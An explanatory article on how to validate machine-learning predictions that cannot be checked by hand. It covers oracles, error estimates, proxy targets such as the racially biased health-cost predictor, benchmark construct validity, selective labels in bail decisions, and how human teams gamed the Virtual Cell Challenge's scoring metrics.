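# Validating machine-learning predictions that people cannot check by hand

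## What can be validated when outputs cannot be checked by hand

Validating a machine-learning model means finding out whether its outputs are good enough for their intended use. The simplest method is to compare each output with the correct answer, which people still do when there are few outputs. For example, Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring process behind cirrhosis. Peltz picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent, picked three. Google DeepMind, which built the agent, reports in its essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that two of the agent's three drugs blocked the scarring in tests on live human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's helped.

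One laboratory can test five drugs. Many models produce far more outputs than that, or outputs for which no such test exists, so anyone who wants to rely on them needs another kind of evidence.

Some scientists already report that testing is falling behind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu's figures that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. These are the scientists' own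 estimates, and the survey recruited respondents through online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, so some may not be worth testing.

### Why checking fails

Some models produce too many outputs to check by hand. The AlphaFold database holds over 200 million protein structures that the AlphaFold 2 model predicted from the proteins' sequences (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025, *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*). Laboratories had determined about 251,000 structures by experiment as of January 2026, according to *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition*, or roughly one for every 800 predictions. A biologist may be able to check the structure of one particular protein in the laboratory, but nobody can check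 the whole database that way.

Other outputs are few, but too long or too difficult for an expert to judge. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, points out in Google DeepMind's essay that one made-up claim on page 10 of a research proposal can invalidate the whole proposal, and that finding it may take a scientist with deep knowledge of the field. Mathematicians have the same complaint about long AI-written proofs, unless the proof is in a formal language that a computer can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that once a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty, the people who judge the answers may themselves need a model's help to find the errors, and this help then needs checking too.

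Other predictions are hard to validate because their outcomes are years away. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* introduces Delphi-2M, a model that estimates a person's rates of more than 1,000 diseases from their medical history and can generate possible health trajectories for up to 20 years. Any doctor can read such a forecast, but a 20-year forecast made in 2026 can't be fully checked until 2046, long after someone has had to decide whether to act on it.

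Some predictions can never be checked. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant would default, and the bank refuses the loan. Neither waiting nor expert review can show whether the applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made.

### The test oracle problem

Software engineers ran into these difficulties well before machine learning became widespread. A *test oracle* is a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of making that distinction for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. Engineers can now generate large numbers of test inputs automatically, but each input is of little use until the output can be judged. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker used the term "non-testable programs"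 for programs that have no oracle, or whose correct output is too difficult to work out in practice. People wrote many of these programs to learn an answer they did not have. The same is true of most predictive models, since there is little reason to build one when the answer is already easy to get.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle $D$ that takes an observed piece of behaviour and returns true or false, or for some behaviour returns nothing. They compare it with an imaginary oracle $G$, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right answer but which, they concede, nobody can know except in trivial cases. The oracle $D$ is *sound* if everything it passes is right ($D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$) and *complete* if it passes everything that is right ($G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$). For example, an answer key that lists only one of a question's three correct answers is sound but incomplete, and an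 examiner who follows it will mark down some students who were right.

Much of the research on oracles is little help in validating a trained model. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 are about judging a program against a formal specification of what it should do. People usually train a model because they cannot write such a specification. For example, no one has a set of rules that defines what makes a photograph show a terrier. Only 56 publications deal with cases where there is no automated oracle.

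### From one output to an error rate

When people cannot check each output, machine-learning practitioners usually test the model on cases with known answers. They measure how often and how badly it errs there, and use the result to estimate its errors on cases without known answers. This practice owes much to disappointment at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall that in 1966 DARPA-funded researchers assigned students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. After two decades of such promises, DARPA adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building models, and a score on data that the builders had not seen.

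The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, one of the cases that Freiesleben and Zezulka study, is useful for defining terms. Researchers used data from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years, and tried to predict how the children were doing at age 15. One task was to predict a child's grade point average (GPA).

A *predictor* is a trained model that maps an input to an output. In the challenge, the input came from 12,942 recorded features of the families, and the output was a number. The *target* is the quantity that the builders train the predictor to predict, here GPA. The *label* is the recorded answer for one child, and the *ground truth* is the fact that the label should record. The two differ if, for example, a parent misremembers a report card. A *proxy* is something measurable that people use in place of what they care about. If they care about how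 much a child has learned, GPA is a proxy, and its *construct validity* is how well it captures learning. The *metric* is the rule that turns predictions and labels into a number, the *score*. A *held-out test set* is labelled data that the organisers do not use to train models or choose between them. For its test set, the challenge used the latest wave of the survey, which was not yet public.

Two quantities carry most of the argument that follows. Write $f$ for the predictor, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the input and label of case $i$, $n$ for the number of cases in the test set, and $\ell$ for the metric's penalty on a single case. The *empirical error* is the average penalty over the test set:

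$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The *expected error* is the average penalty over the whole population from which the test cases came, with $X$ and $Y$ standing for the input and label of a randomly chosen member:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Anyone with the test set can calculate the empirical error. People want to know the expected error, which they can only estimate.

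Suppose four invented teenagers have GPAs of 3.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.0, and a predictor gives 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8. It misses by 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. If the penalty is the square of the miss, the empirical error is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.64) / 4 = 0.25. To interpret that error, we need a *baseline*, a simple rule that a predictor ought to beat. Predicting the average from the training data, say 2.75, for every child produces an error of 0.3125. The challenge reported the proportional improvement over that baseline, which here is 1 − 0.25/0.3125 = 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. This would have been a good score in the contest, where the best of the 160 real submissions scored 0.19 for GPA.

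Both formulas use the label rather than the ground truth, so a predictor that reproduces the mistakes in the records will have a low error by either one.

An error rate also doesn't show which individual outputs are wrong. Suppose biologists could check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs of a model that had produced 200 million, and found 50 wrong. The estimated error rate would be 5%, which implies about 10million wrong outputs, but the biologists could identify only the 50 in their sample. The average also doesn't show where the errors are concentrated. The error rate could be 2% on nine-tenths of the cases and 32% on the remaining tenth, and the 5% average would badly mislead a user whose cases all come from that tenth. AlphaFold recovers some of this detail by attaching a confidence value to each part of each structure, but these values are also model outputs and need validation too.

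How much it helps to validate a model on a sample of cases depends on why its outputs cannot be checked by hand. Sampling works well when there are too many outputs to check, because a modest random sample can represent a huge collection. It works tolerably when outcomes take time to appear, because old records already contain what happened next. Delphi-2M's developers, for example, trained it on 0.4 million participants in the UK Biobank, a British health study, and validated it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. This approach assumes that future patients will resemble past ones. Sampling alone does not help with proofs that no expert can follow, because experts cannot follow the sampled proofs either. It also does not help with refused loan applicants, because there is no record of whether any of them would have repaid.

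### From a test score to a decision

People rarely want a test score for its own sake. They want to say that a model will work on their own data, or that it can recognise images, or that a hospital should use it. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat each of these claims as an inference that needs its own assumptions, a way of thinking they take from the theory of psychological and educational tests, where a score on a sheet of puzzles has to support a claim about a person's ability. In their notation a set of measurements $M(F)$ on models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, yields an inference $I$:

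$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

They borrow the test theorist Michael Kane's image of a bridge, in which each assumption is a span. A single failed assumption can invalidate the conclusion, even if the others are sound. When the evidence for an assumption is weak, they advise claiming less.

*Generalization* is the inference from a model's test score to its performance on new cases of the same kind, or from the empirical to the expected error. Three conditions are together sufficient for it, though weaker versions will sometimes do. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody can have used them for training. The cases must be drawn independently from one unchanging population. There must also be enough cases for the average error to be stable, a requirement that statisticians can express as an error bound. No direct test can confirm the second condition. It serves more as an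 instruction for collecting data, and it limits the claim to the population that the collectors actually sampled.

*Extrapolation* means inferring from a model's error on one test that it will have a similar error on related tests that use other data. This assumes that performance holds up when the problem or the population changes somewhat, and that a score on one metric is informative about scores on others. The record is mixed for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard contest in computer vision. When Recht and other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, successful models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how often any of them errs. Rankings are useful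 to researchers who want to track progress in their field, but less useful to a clinic, which needs to know how often a model will be wrong about its own patients.

*Conceptualization* is the step from tests to the task people have in mind when they say "image classification" or "diagnosis". This step requires assuming that the learning problem captures the essentials of the task, that the data cover the relevant classes, and that the metric reflects success. The evidence for these assumptions is largely conceptual, so it is easy to skip. The ImageNet contest gave each picture a single label and let a model make five guesses, counting the prediction as correct if the label was among them. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as correct. Two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and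 a street sign would count as an error, even if the picture showed a dog sitting in a street.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss an inference about *predictability*: if many models score poorly, then no model could do much better. They do not think the Fragile Families results support the strong form of this inference.

The *decision* inference goes from a claim about performance to an action by adding a rule for what to do, such as starting a gas-fired power station when the forecast for wind power falls below some level. This requires three further assumptions: that the rule reflects the costs and benefits of acting, that it is fair across the groups it affects, and that using it has no harmful wider effects. Accuracy alone does not guarantee any of these. A wind forecast with a small average error can still be expensive if its few large misses fall on the coldest evenings of the year,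 and a school test that measures ability well may change what teachers teach once the results count. Freiesleben and Zezulka also note that a good reason not to act on a score in some setting is not, by itself, a reason to doubt the score.

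## Choosing what the model should predict

Researchers must choose what a model should predict before they can measure its error. A mistake in that choice is hard to discover later, because a held-out test compares the model's predictions with labels that record the same thing as the training labels.

GPA is a simple example of the problem. Suppose two teenagers have learned equally much, but one's school grades half a point more generously, so their GPAs are 3.0 and 3.5. A model that predicts 3.25 for both has an average squared error of 0.0625. A model that also accounts for how each school grades predicts 3.0 and 3.5, with zero error. Anyone who cares about learning should prefer the first model because it treats the two students alike, but it has the higher error.

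Collecting more data does not solve this. Write $Y$ for the label and $Y^*$ for the quantity people care about. If the penalty is the square of the miss, the predictor with the lowest possible expected error gives, for each input $x$, the average label of all cases with that input. This differs from the best estimate of $Y^*$ by

$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] - \mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X = x]$$

A larger training set brings the predictor closer to the average label but does not change $b(x)$. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the predictor's distance from the labels. Neither set contains $Y^*$, so neither can show how large $b(x)$ is.

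### From the aim to the label

People who choose a target can look for this gap in four steps:

1. Name the quantity that matters for the decision, without reference to the data at hand.
2. Say what the records literally measure, who made them and why.
3. List the ways in which the two can differ, and for which people.
4. Find another measure of the same quantity, one the model was not trained on, and compare the predictions with it group by group.

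Naming the quantity takes care because people can use the same term for different things. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of "mathematical ability". A software engineer may mean accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare a model's abilities with a person's. Branford and Kraft recommend a procedure from Hanna Wallach and other researchers, who choose one definition for one purpose before they design any measurement.

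Records often measure something narrower or broader than their name suggests. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions built a model to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. That label also covers honest mistakes, so a group that makes more of them will look more fraudulent. Investigators later found that the model's errors were unevenly distributed by age and disability. Employers have a similar problem when they want to know who would do well in a job but have records only of whom they hired. Amazon's recruiting model marked down applicants from women's colleges.

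When people write the labels, the wording of the question affects their answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) compares two ways of labelling the same material. Annotators say either whether a fact holds, such as whether a dog looks aggressive, or whether a rule has been broken, such as a building's ban on aggressive dogs. The two sets of labels differ, and so do the decisions of models trained on them. A developer who wants a model to apply the rule therefore can't assume that factual labels are adequate.

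*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats human labelling as a form of measurement, cites research suggesting that even random labelling mistakes can distort predictions in one direction. Suppose clerks record a yes-or-no outcome wrongly in 10% of cases, regardless of the case. If the true chance of "yes" is $p$, the chance of a recorded "yes" is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, or $0.1 + 0.8p$. A true risk of 2% then looks like 11.6%, and a true risk of 90% looks like 82%. Both wrong figures would appear correct on a test set labelled by the same clerks, because it would have the same error rate.

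### Health-care cost in place of health need

The best-documented case of a mistaken target comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments, among other help. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial predictors to find the patients who most need one. By industry estimates, such predictors score about 200 million people a year.

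Outsiders can seldom examine a commercial model closely. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the inputs, scores and label of one widely used predictor, along with patients' medical records from a large academic hospital. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The predictor used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

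The model was meant to identify health need, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared its scores with a separate measure of need, the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also indicated greater need among Black patients, who had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

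A test against spending would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The predictor was well *calibrated* across the two groups, meaning that the same score went with roughly the same average outcome in each. Predicting cost accurately produced the bias, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

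Comparing the groups' average spending would not have exposed the problem either, because Black patients in the sample cost about 12% more than white patients. They also had about 58% more chronic conditions, so the higher spending did not keep up with their need.

To estimate how the error affected who was identified for the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

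They then trained three new predictors in the same way on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and how many of these patients were Black.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
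|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor was the best at predicting the label it was trained on, and all of them predicted the other labels reasonably well. Anyone who compared them only on total costs would have chosen the one trained on total costs, even though it captured the least illness and selected the fewest Black patients.

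Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

There were reasons to predict cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to compare the ten most widely used predictors. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients have worse access to care, some of their illness would tend to go uncounted, so the true gap may be larger than the study found. The laboratory results also make it unlikely that the gap comes only from the way conditions were counted.

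When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the training method.

Developers do not always have a better label. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes giving the model inputs built from criteria that experts consider relevant to the real aim, so that it has less opportunity to learn the label's distortions. Earlier work that it cites found that removing selected inputs can improve predictions of the true outcome. In the GPA example, a predictor without information about schools could not learn their grading habits. Removing an input may not be enough, though,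 because other inputs may carry the same information. The health-care predictor was racially biased even though it never received patients' race.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this problem since they began testing for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call such a trait a *construct*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes several forms of evidence for construct validity.

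A measure has *face validity* if it looks sensible at first sight, and *content validity* if it covers all the important aspects of the construct. *Ecological validity* is relevance to real settings, and *predictive validity* is the ability to forecast later performance. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and *criterion validity* if it agrees with an accepted outside standard. It has *discriminant validity* if it agrees less well with measures of other things. As a measure of health need, spending has face validity and some convergent validity, because sicker people tend to use more care. Its discriminant validity is weak because it also reflects how easily a patient can get care.

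Coston has turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. The person running it lists one or more acceptable outcomes $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$, such as a student's GPA and employment after graduation, and one outcome $\tilde{Y}$ that the predictor should not be predicting, such as the student's race. The test first adjusts the predictor's outputs separately for each outcome, so that an outcome does not look easy to predict merely because it is rare. Discriminant validity then requires

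$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde{Y}, f(X))] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y_j, f(X))] \quad \text{for every } j$$

The predictor must do worse on the forbidden outcome than on every acceptable one. In Coston's admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race. The result for race is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference.

Passing the test is also limited evidence. The health-care predictor might well have passed, because a score can forecast spending much better than it identifies race and still understate Black patients' needs. Coston therefore recommends combining the test with checks on other forms of validity.

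### What language-model benchmarks measure

Developers of language models often try to measure broad qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety" with *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with a metric attached. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school-level word problems and is scored by counting exactly correct answers. Its builders present the score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

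Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark builders justify such claims. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 articles that met their criteria. Of these, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

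The tasks often differed from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused human exams or other existing material. Bean and colleagues note that a mathematics exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that scores well on it may not do as well on problems with awkward numbers.

These percentages are approximate. Agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also weighted obscure and famous benchmarks equally. Branford and Kraft conclude from it that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, which goes further than the evidence, because a benchmark may be valid even if the article describing it doesn't argue that it is. Readers of such an article, though, have no particular reason to think the benchmark is valid.

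Researchers sometimes replace even the benchmark with something easier to run, such as a small selection of its questions from which they estimate the full score. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that these estimates fail for the best-performing models. Someone using these estimates to find the best model could therefore miss it.

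### Selective labels

A label can record the right thing and still mislead if it exists only for some people. Judges who decide on bail want to know, among other things, whether a defendant would reoffend if released before trial, but the records show this only for defendants who were released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

Suppose 1,000 invented defendants have identical files. Half of them have relatives in the courtroom who promise to supervise them. If released, 10% of this half would reoffend, compared with 50% of the other half. The judge sees the relatives, whom no file mentions, and releases only the defendants who have them. The records then show 500 releases and 50 new offences, so a predictor trained on them learns a risk of 10% for this file. A held-out test on other released defendants confirms that figure. If a court relied on the prediction and released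 everyone, 300 of the 1,000 (30%) would reoffend.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, gets around part of this problem in a study of bail decisions in New York City. Its main label is failure to appear in court, because state law told judges to consider only that risk. The method relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases being assigned to judges largely by chance. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80 of a comparable 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if they had been jailed. They then compare how often the remaining 80 and the strict judge's 80 failed to appear, which doesn't require knowing what any jailed defendant would have done.

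The comparison can test a predictor that jails more people than the lenient judges do, but not one that would release people whom even those judges jailed. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes running into the same limit while advising a company on small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants whom a loan officer had approved.

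D'Amour's article explains newer work in which Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues show how much a randomised trial can add. In such a trial, judges see a model's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. Suppose that without the recommendation they release 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 140 reoffend, and that with it they release 750 of another 1,000, of whom 135 reoffend. Let $N$ be the unknown number in each group who would reoffend if everyone were released. Randomisation makes this number about equal in the two groups. Without the recommendation, judges jail 300 people, of whom $N - 140$ would have reoffended, so they jail $440 - N$ people needlessly. With it, they needlessly jail $250 - (N - 135)$, or $385 - N$. $N$ cancels when we subtract, so the recommendation leads judges to jail about 55 fewer people needlessly, and five fewer people reoffend.

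The trial cannot say exactly how the model would do if it made the decisions alone, because it might release people whom the judges jailed. Ben-Michael and colleagues can only put limits on the answer, by supposing first that all of these people would reoffend and then that none would. With one group of judges for comparison, the distance between the limits is

$$(1 + \ell_{01}) \Pr(\text{judge jails, model releases})$$

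where $\ell_{01}$ is the cost of a needless jailing relative to the cost of releasing someone who reoffends. If the two mistakes cost the same and the model would release 10% of all defendants against the judge's decision, the limits are 0.2 apart. That could easily be too wide to show whether the model or the judge is better. Combining both groups in the trial narrows the range.

### When a rough target is good enough

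Rejecting every proxy would rule out all the targets discussed so far, since each is a proxy to some degree, including the number of chronic conditions. People also rely on proxies. A judge who goes by a defendant's manner in court is using one that nobody has written down or tested. Advocates of prediction therefore argue for comparing a rough target with the judgment it would replace.

A good deal of evidence supports them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites research, going back to Paul Meehl's work in 1954, in which statistical models predicted better than people. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan, who also worked on the health-care study, describe judges who treat similar defendants very differently and release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

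A model's advantage over people is not always large. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) revisits an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used by courts, was right 65% of the time. The 2020 study got a similar result under similar conditions, but statistical models beat people on three other datasets.

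Many such comparisons score both models and judges on arrests, a proxy for crime, because courts have records of arrests but can only infer crimes. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, a model can gain accuracy by predicting where the police will be, while a judge who correctly predicts crime gets no credit for it. The finding that models beat people at predicting arrests is sound, but it does not settle which predicts crime better.

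The evidence needed to settle such a question depends on whether anyone could measure the real quantity, a distinction that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) draws. Health need can be measured, though doing so is expensive. A hospital could thoroughly examine a random sample of patients, including some whom neither the model nor the doctors would have chosen, and see whose choices better matched the results in each group of patients. If the model did better in every group, its rough target would be a weak objection to using it in place of the doctors' unaided choices, but still a reason to look for a better label. If the model did better on average but worse for Black patients, the hospital would know where the target had failed.

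Researchers cannot measure true criminal behaviour in this way, so they have to ask how wrong the proxy, arrests, would need to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a model gives one defendant a 12% chance of a new arrest and another, from a different neighbourhood, a 9% chance. If an offence is equally likely to lead to arrest in both neighbourhoods, the first defendant is more likely to offend. If arrests per offence are more than a third higher in the first defendant's neighbourhood, the second defendant is more likely to offend. Surveys that ask residents about crimes they have suffered, including unreported ones, could help show whether a difference of that size is plausible.

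## Choosing the score that counts as success

A metric determines which errors count, so it can reward poor predictions even when the target is right and the labels are accurate. For example, ImageNet's top-5 rule counts an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses matches the label. The rule allows for photographs that show several things but carry only one label. But if one guess is right, the other four don't affect the score, so a developer gains nothing by replacing an absurd guess with a sensible wrong one.

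### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Choosing a metric is harder when each prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppressing one gene in a cell may change the activity of many others. Biologists measure these changes with Perturb-seq, an experiment in which they suppress a gene in a batch of cells and count the RNA molecules in each cell to estimate how active its genes are. A model that predicted the results well could help researchers choose which drugs to test, or study cells that are hard to grow in a laboratory.

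In 2025 Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, began an annual contest for such models, the Virtual Cell Challenge. Its researchers suppressed 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. Arc gave teams the results for 150 of these genes for training, used another 50 for a public leaderboard, and used the remaining 100 for the final ranking (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PRiMeFlow*). For each suppressed gene, teams had to predict the activity of about 18,000 genes. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

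Arc scored the predictions with three metrics:

- *Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured activity across all genes.
- The *differential expression score* (DES) reflects whether a model identifies the genes that became more active and those that became less active.
- The *perturbation discrimination score* (PDS) reflects whether the predicted effect of suppressing a gene is closer to the measured effect of suppressing that gene than to the effects of suppressing others.

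BiopharmaTrend (2025) reported at the launch that Arc measured all three relative to a baseline built from averages of the training data. Arc combined the three measures into one score.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on MAE. Much of the variation in RNA counts is noise, and most genes barely respond to any one suppression, so a model can easily increase its MAE by predicting small changes that do not occur. Suppose 50 of the 18,000 genes each change by 1 unit and the rest do not change. A baseline that predicts no change has a total error of 50. A model that predicts all 50 changes perfectly, but is off by 0.01 on each of the other 17,950 genes, has a total error of 179.5. A biologist would much prefer this model, although its MAE is more than three times the baseline's.

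### A penalty that stopped at zero

Arc did not deduct points from a team whose MAE was worse than the baseline, so a team could raise its score by distorting its predictions. Suppose each metric is scaled so that the baseline gets 0 and a perfect prediction gets 1, and the three are averaged. A model's original predictions get 0.2 for DES, 0.3 for PDS and −0.1 for MAE. If negative values count as 0, the average is 0.17. The developers then distort the predictions, which raises the DES score to 0.3 and the PDS score to 0.6 but lowers the MAE score to −5. The average rises to 0.3. If negative values counted in full, it would have fallen to −1.37.

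Participants soon found such distortions. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), a blog post written shortly before the deadline, reports that people on the contest's forum had multiplied their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or putting them on a logarithmic scale. Random data treated this way sometimes outscored the top models. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (claudiachu99) describes a group of classmates who set out to predict the effects of unseen suppressions but switched to exploiting features they had noticed in the training data to raise their DES. Some leading teams were open about doing this, with entries named "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion" (nathanlapierre731428, *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*).

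Arc Institute acknowledges that MAE had stopped influencing the leaderboard, but says teams could not win just by knowing the metrics' quirks, because they still needed real biological information to do well on DES. This is compatible with the blog post, which describes the public leaderboard before the final test. The winning methods support Arc's account, since the top three teams all drew on real experiments in other cells, though they also tailored their models to the metrics. The winner, from the company BioMap Research, trained its model on a combination of PDS and DES with only a small weight on MAE. The runner-up recognised that PDS counted about twice as much as DES in the final score. The third-placed team multiplied all its predictions by a constant chosen to raise PDS.

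In a comment after the results, claudiachu99 observed that the top methods had not tried to predict the size of effects accurately, because neither PDS nor DES required it. The ranking is some evidence that the winners could predict which genes respond and in which direction, but almost no evidence that they could predict how strongly. It is also weak evidence for complex models, since a simple regression method from 1970 finished 15th, as its developers report in Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

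Arc thought it would be unfair to change the scoring during the contest, so it added a separate Generalist Prize of $100,000. This prize used the original three metrics and four others that Arc had used to evaluate its own model, including correlations between predicted and measured changes. Arc took the 50 final entries with the best original scores, ranked them on each of the seven metrics, and gave the prize to Altos Labs, the team with the best average rank.

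Averaging ranks penalized a bad MAE again, since a team that finished last on it lost places. But it ignored the size of the gaps between teams, so an enormous error hurt a team no more than an error slightly worse than the next team's. A team that had accepted a worse original score to predict effect sizes accurately might also have missed the top 50 and never been considered.

### Why larger predictions scored better

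The third-placed team's trick of multiplying its predictions works because of how PDS measures distance. For each suppressed gene, PDS ranks every measured effect in the test by its distance from the predicted effect. The prediction scores 1 if the correct effect is the closest and 0 if it is the furthest, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Arc defined distance as the sum of the absolute differences over all genes.

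Suppose there are only two genes to measure. The true effect is (4, 4), meaning that both genes become more active by 4 units, and a rival effect, from suppressing a different gene, is (1, −1). A model predicts (1, 1), which has the right direction but is too small. Its distance is 3 + 3 = 6 from the true effect and 0 + 2 = 2 from the rival, so the rival is the closer match. If the developers multiply the prediction by 100, it becomes (100, 100), and the distances become 96 + 96 = 192 from the true effect and 99 + 101 = 200 from the rival. The prediction is now closer to the true effect, although it is 25 times too large.

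The same thing happens with any number of genes. Write $p_j$, $t_j$ and $r_j$ for the predicted, true and rival effects on gene $j$, and $s_j$ for the sign of $p_j$, which is 1 or −1. Multiply the whole prediction by a positive number $c$. Once $c$ is large enough for $c|p_j|$ to exceed both $|t_j|$ and $|r_j|$ for every gene, each absolute difference simplifies:

$$|c\,p_j - t_j| = c\,|p_j| - s_j t_j$$

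Adding these up over all genes gives the two distances:

$$d(cp, t) = c\sum_j |p_j| - \sum_j s_j t_j, \qquad d(cp, r) = c\sum_j |p_j| - \sum_j s_j r_j$$

The term with $c$ is the same in both, so it cancels when we compare them. The prediction is closer to the true effect than to the rival whenever

$$\sum_j s_j t_j > \sum_j s_j r_j$$

The result now depends only on the signs of the predicted changes, not their sizes. A model passes by getting the direction right for the genes that change most. In the example, the two sums are 8 and 0, so 192 and 200 differ by 8. The match is correct for every multiplier above 2, so the perfect prediction (4, 4) earns the same PDS as (100, 100).

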